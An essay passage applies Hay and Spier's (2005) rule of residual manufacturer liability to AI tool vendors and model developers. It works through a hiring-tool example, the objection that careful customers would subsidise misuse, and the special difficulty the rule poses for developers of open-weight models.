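Another remedy is to make a product's manufacturer pay whatever damages its customers can't. Hay and Spier (2005) studied this in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*. They think customers alone should be liable if they can pay for all the harm they do, because they will then use the product carefully and pay more for a safer one.

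This reasoning fails when customers have too little money to pay for all the harm they cause, because they ignore the part they will never pay for. Hay and Spier found that, if customers are otherwise alike, the most efficient rule makes each customer pay first and the manufacturer cover the rest. Suppose an employer with $100,000 uses a hiring tool in a way that causes $300,000 of harm. The employer pays $100,000 and the tool's vendor pays $200,000. The employer still stands to lose everything it owns, and the vendor gains from designing the tool so that careless use does less damage. The vendor will also raise its price to cover these payments, which discourages customers whose use is worth less than the harm it causes. If the vendor can't pay either, the same reasoning would make the model developer cover what remains.

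The obvious objection to this rule is that a careful developer would pay for other people's misuse. Joint and several liability applies only to companies that share legal responsibility, but this rule would also apply to a developer that did nothing wrong. The developer's careful customers would pay too. If ten of its 1,000 customers each left a shortfall of $200,000, the developer would have to collect another $2,000 from every customer. An employer that gained only $1,500 a year from the tool at the old price would then stop using it, despite never having harmed anyone.

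Supporters can reply that somebody has to bear the $200,000, and that the victim is usually the worst choice because the victim had no say in who bought the tool. The developer can refuse risky customers, require customers to carry insurance, block dangerous uses or cut off a customer that ignores its terms. If it requires insurance, careful customers may pay less than reckless ones, and most of the $2,000 surcharge disappears.

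This reply is stronger if the developer can tell its customers apart. Hay and Spier accepted part of the objection. They found that the rule distorts how much of the product people buy when those who value it most are either more or less likely than others to cause harm, and that it distorts the product's safety when customers differ in wealth. In either case, it may be better to hold only the customers liable. The customers of a general-purpose model range from multinational banks to single pharmacies, so the case for the rule is stronger for a specialized tool whose buyers are similar. The case is weakest for a developer that gives away its model's weights, because it can't add the cost of liability to a price and often doesn't know who its users are.
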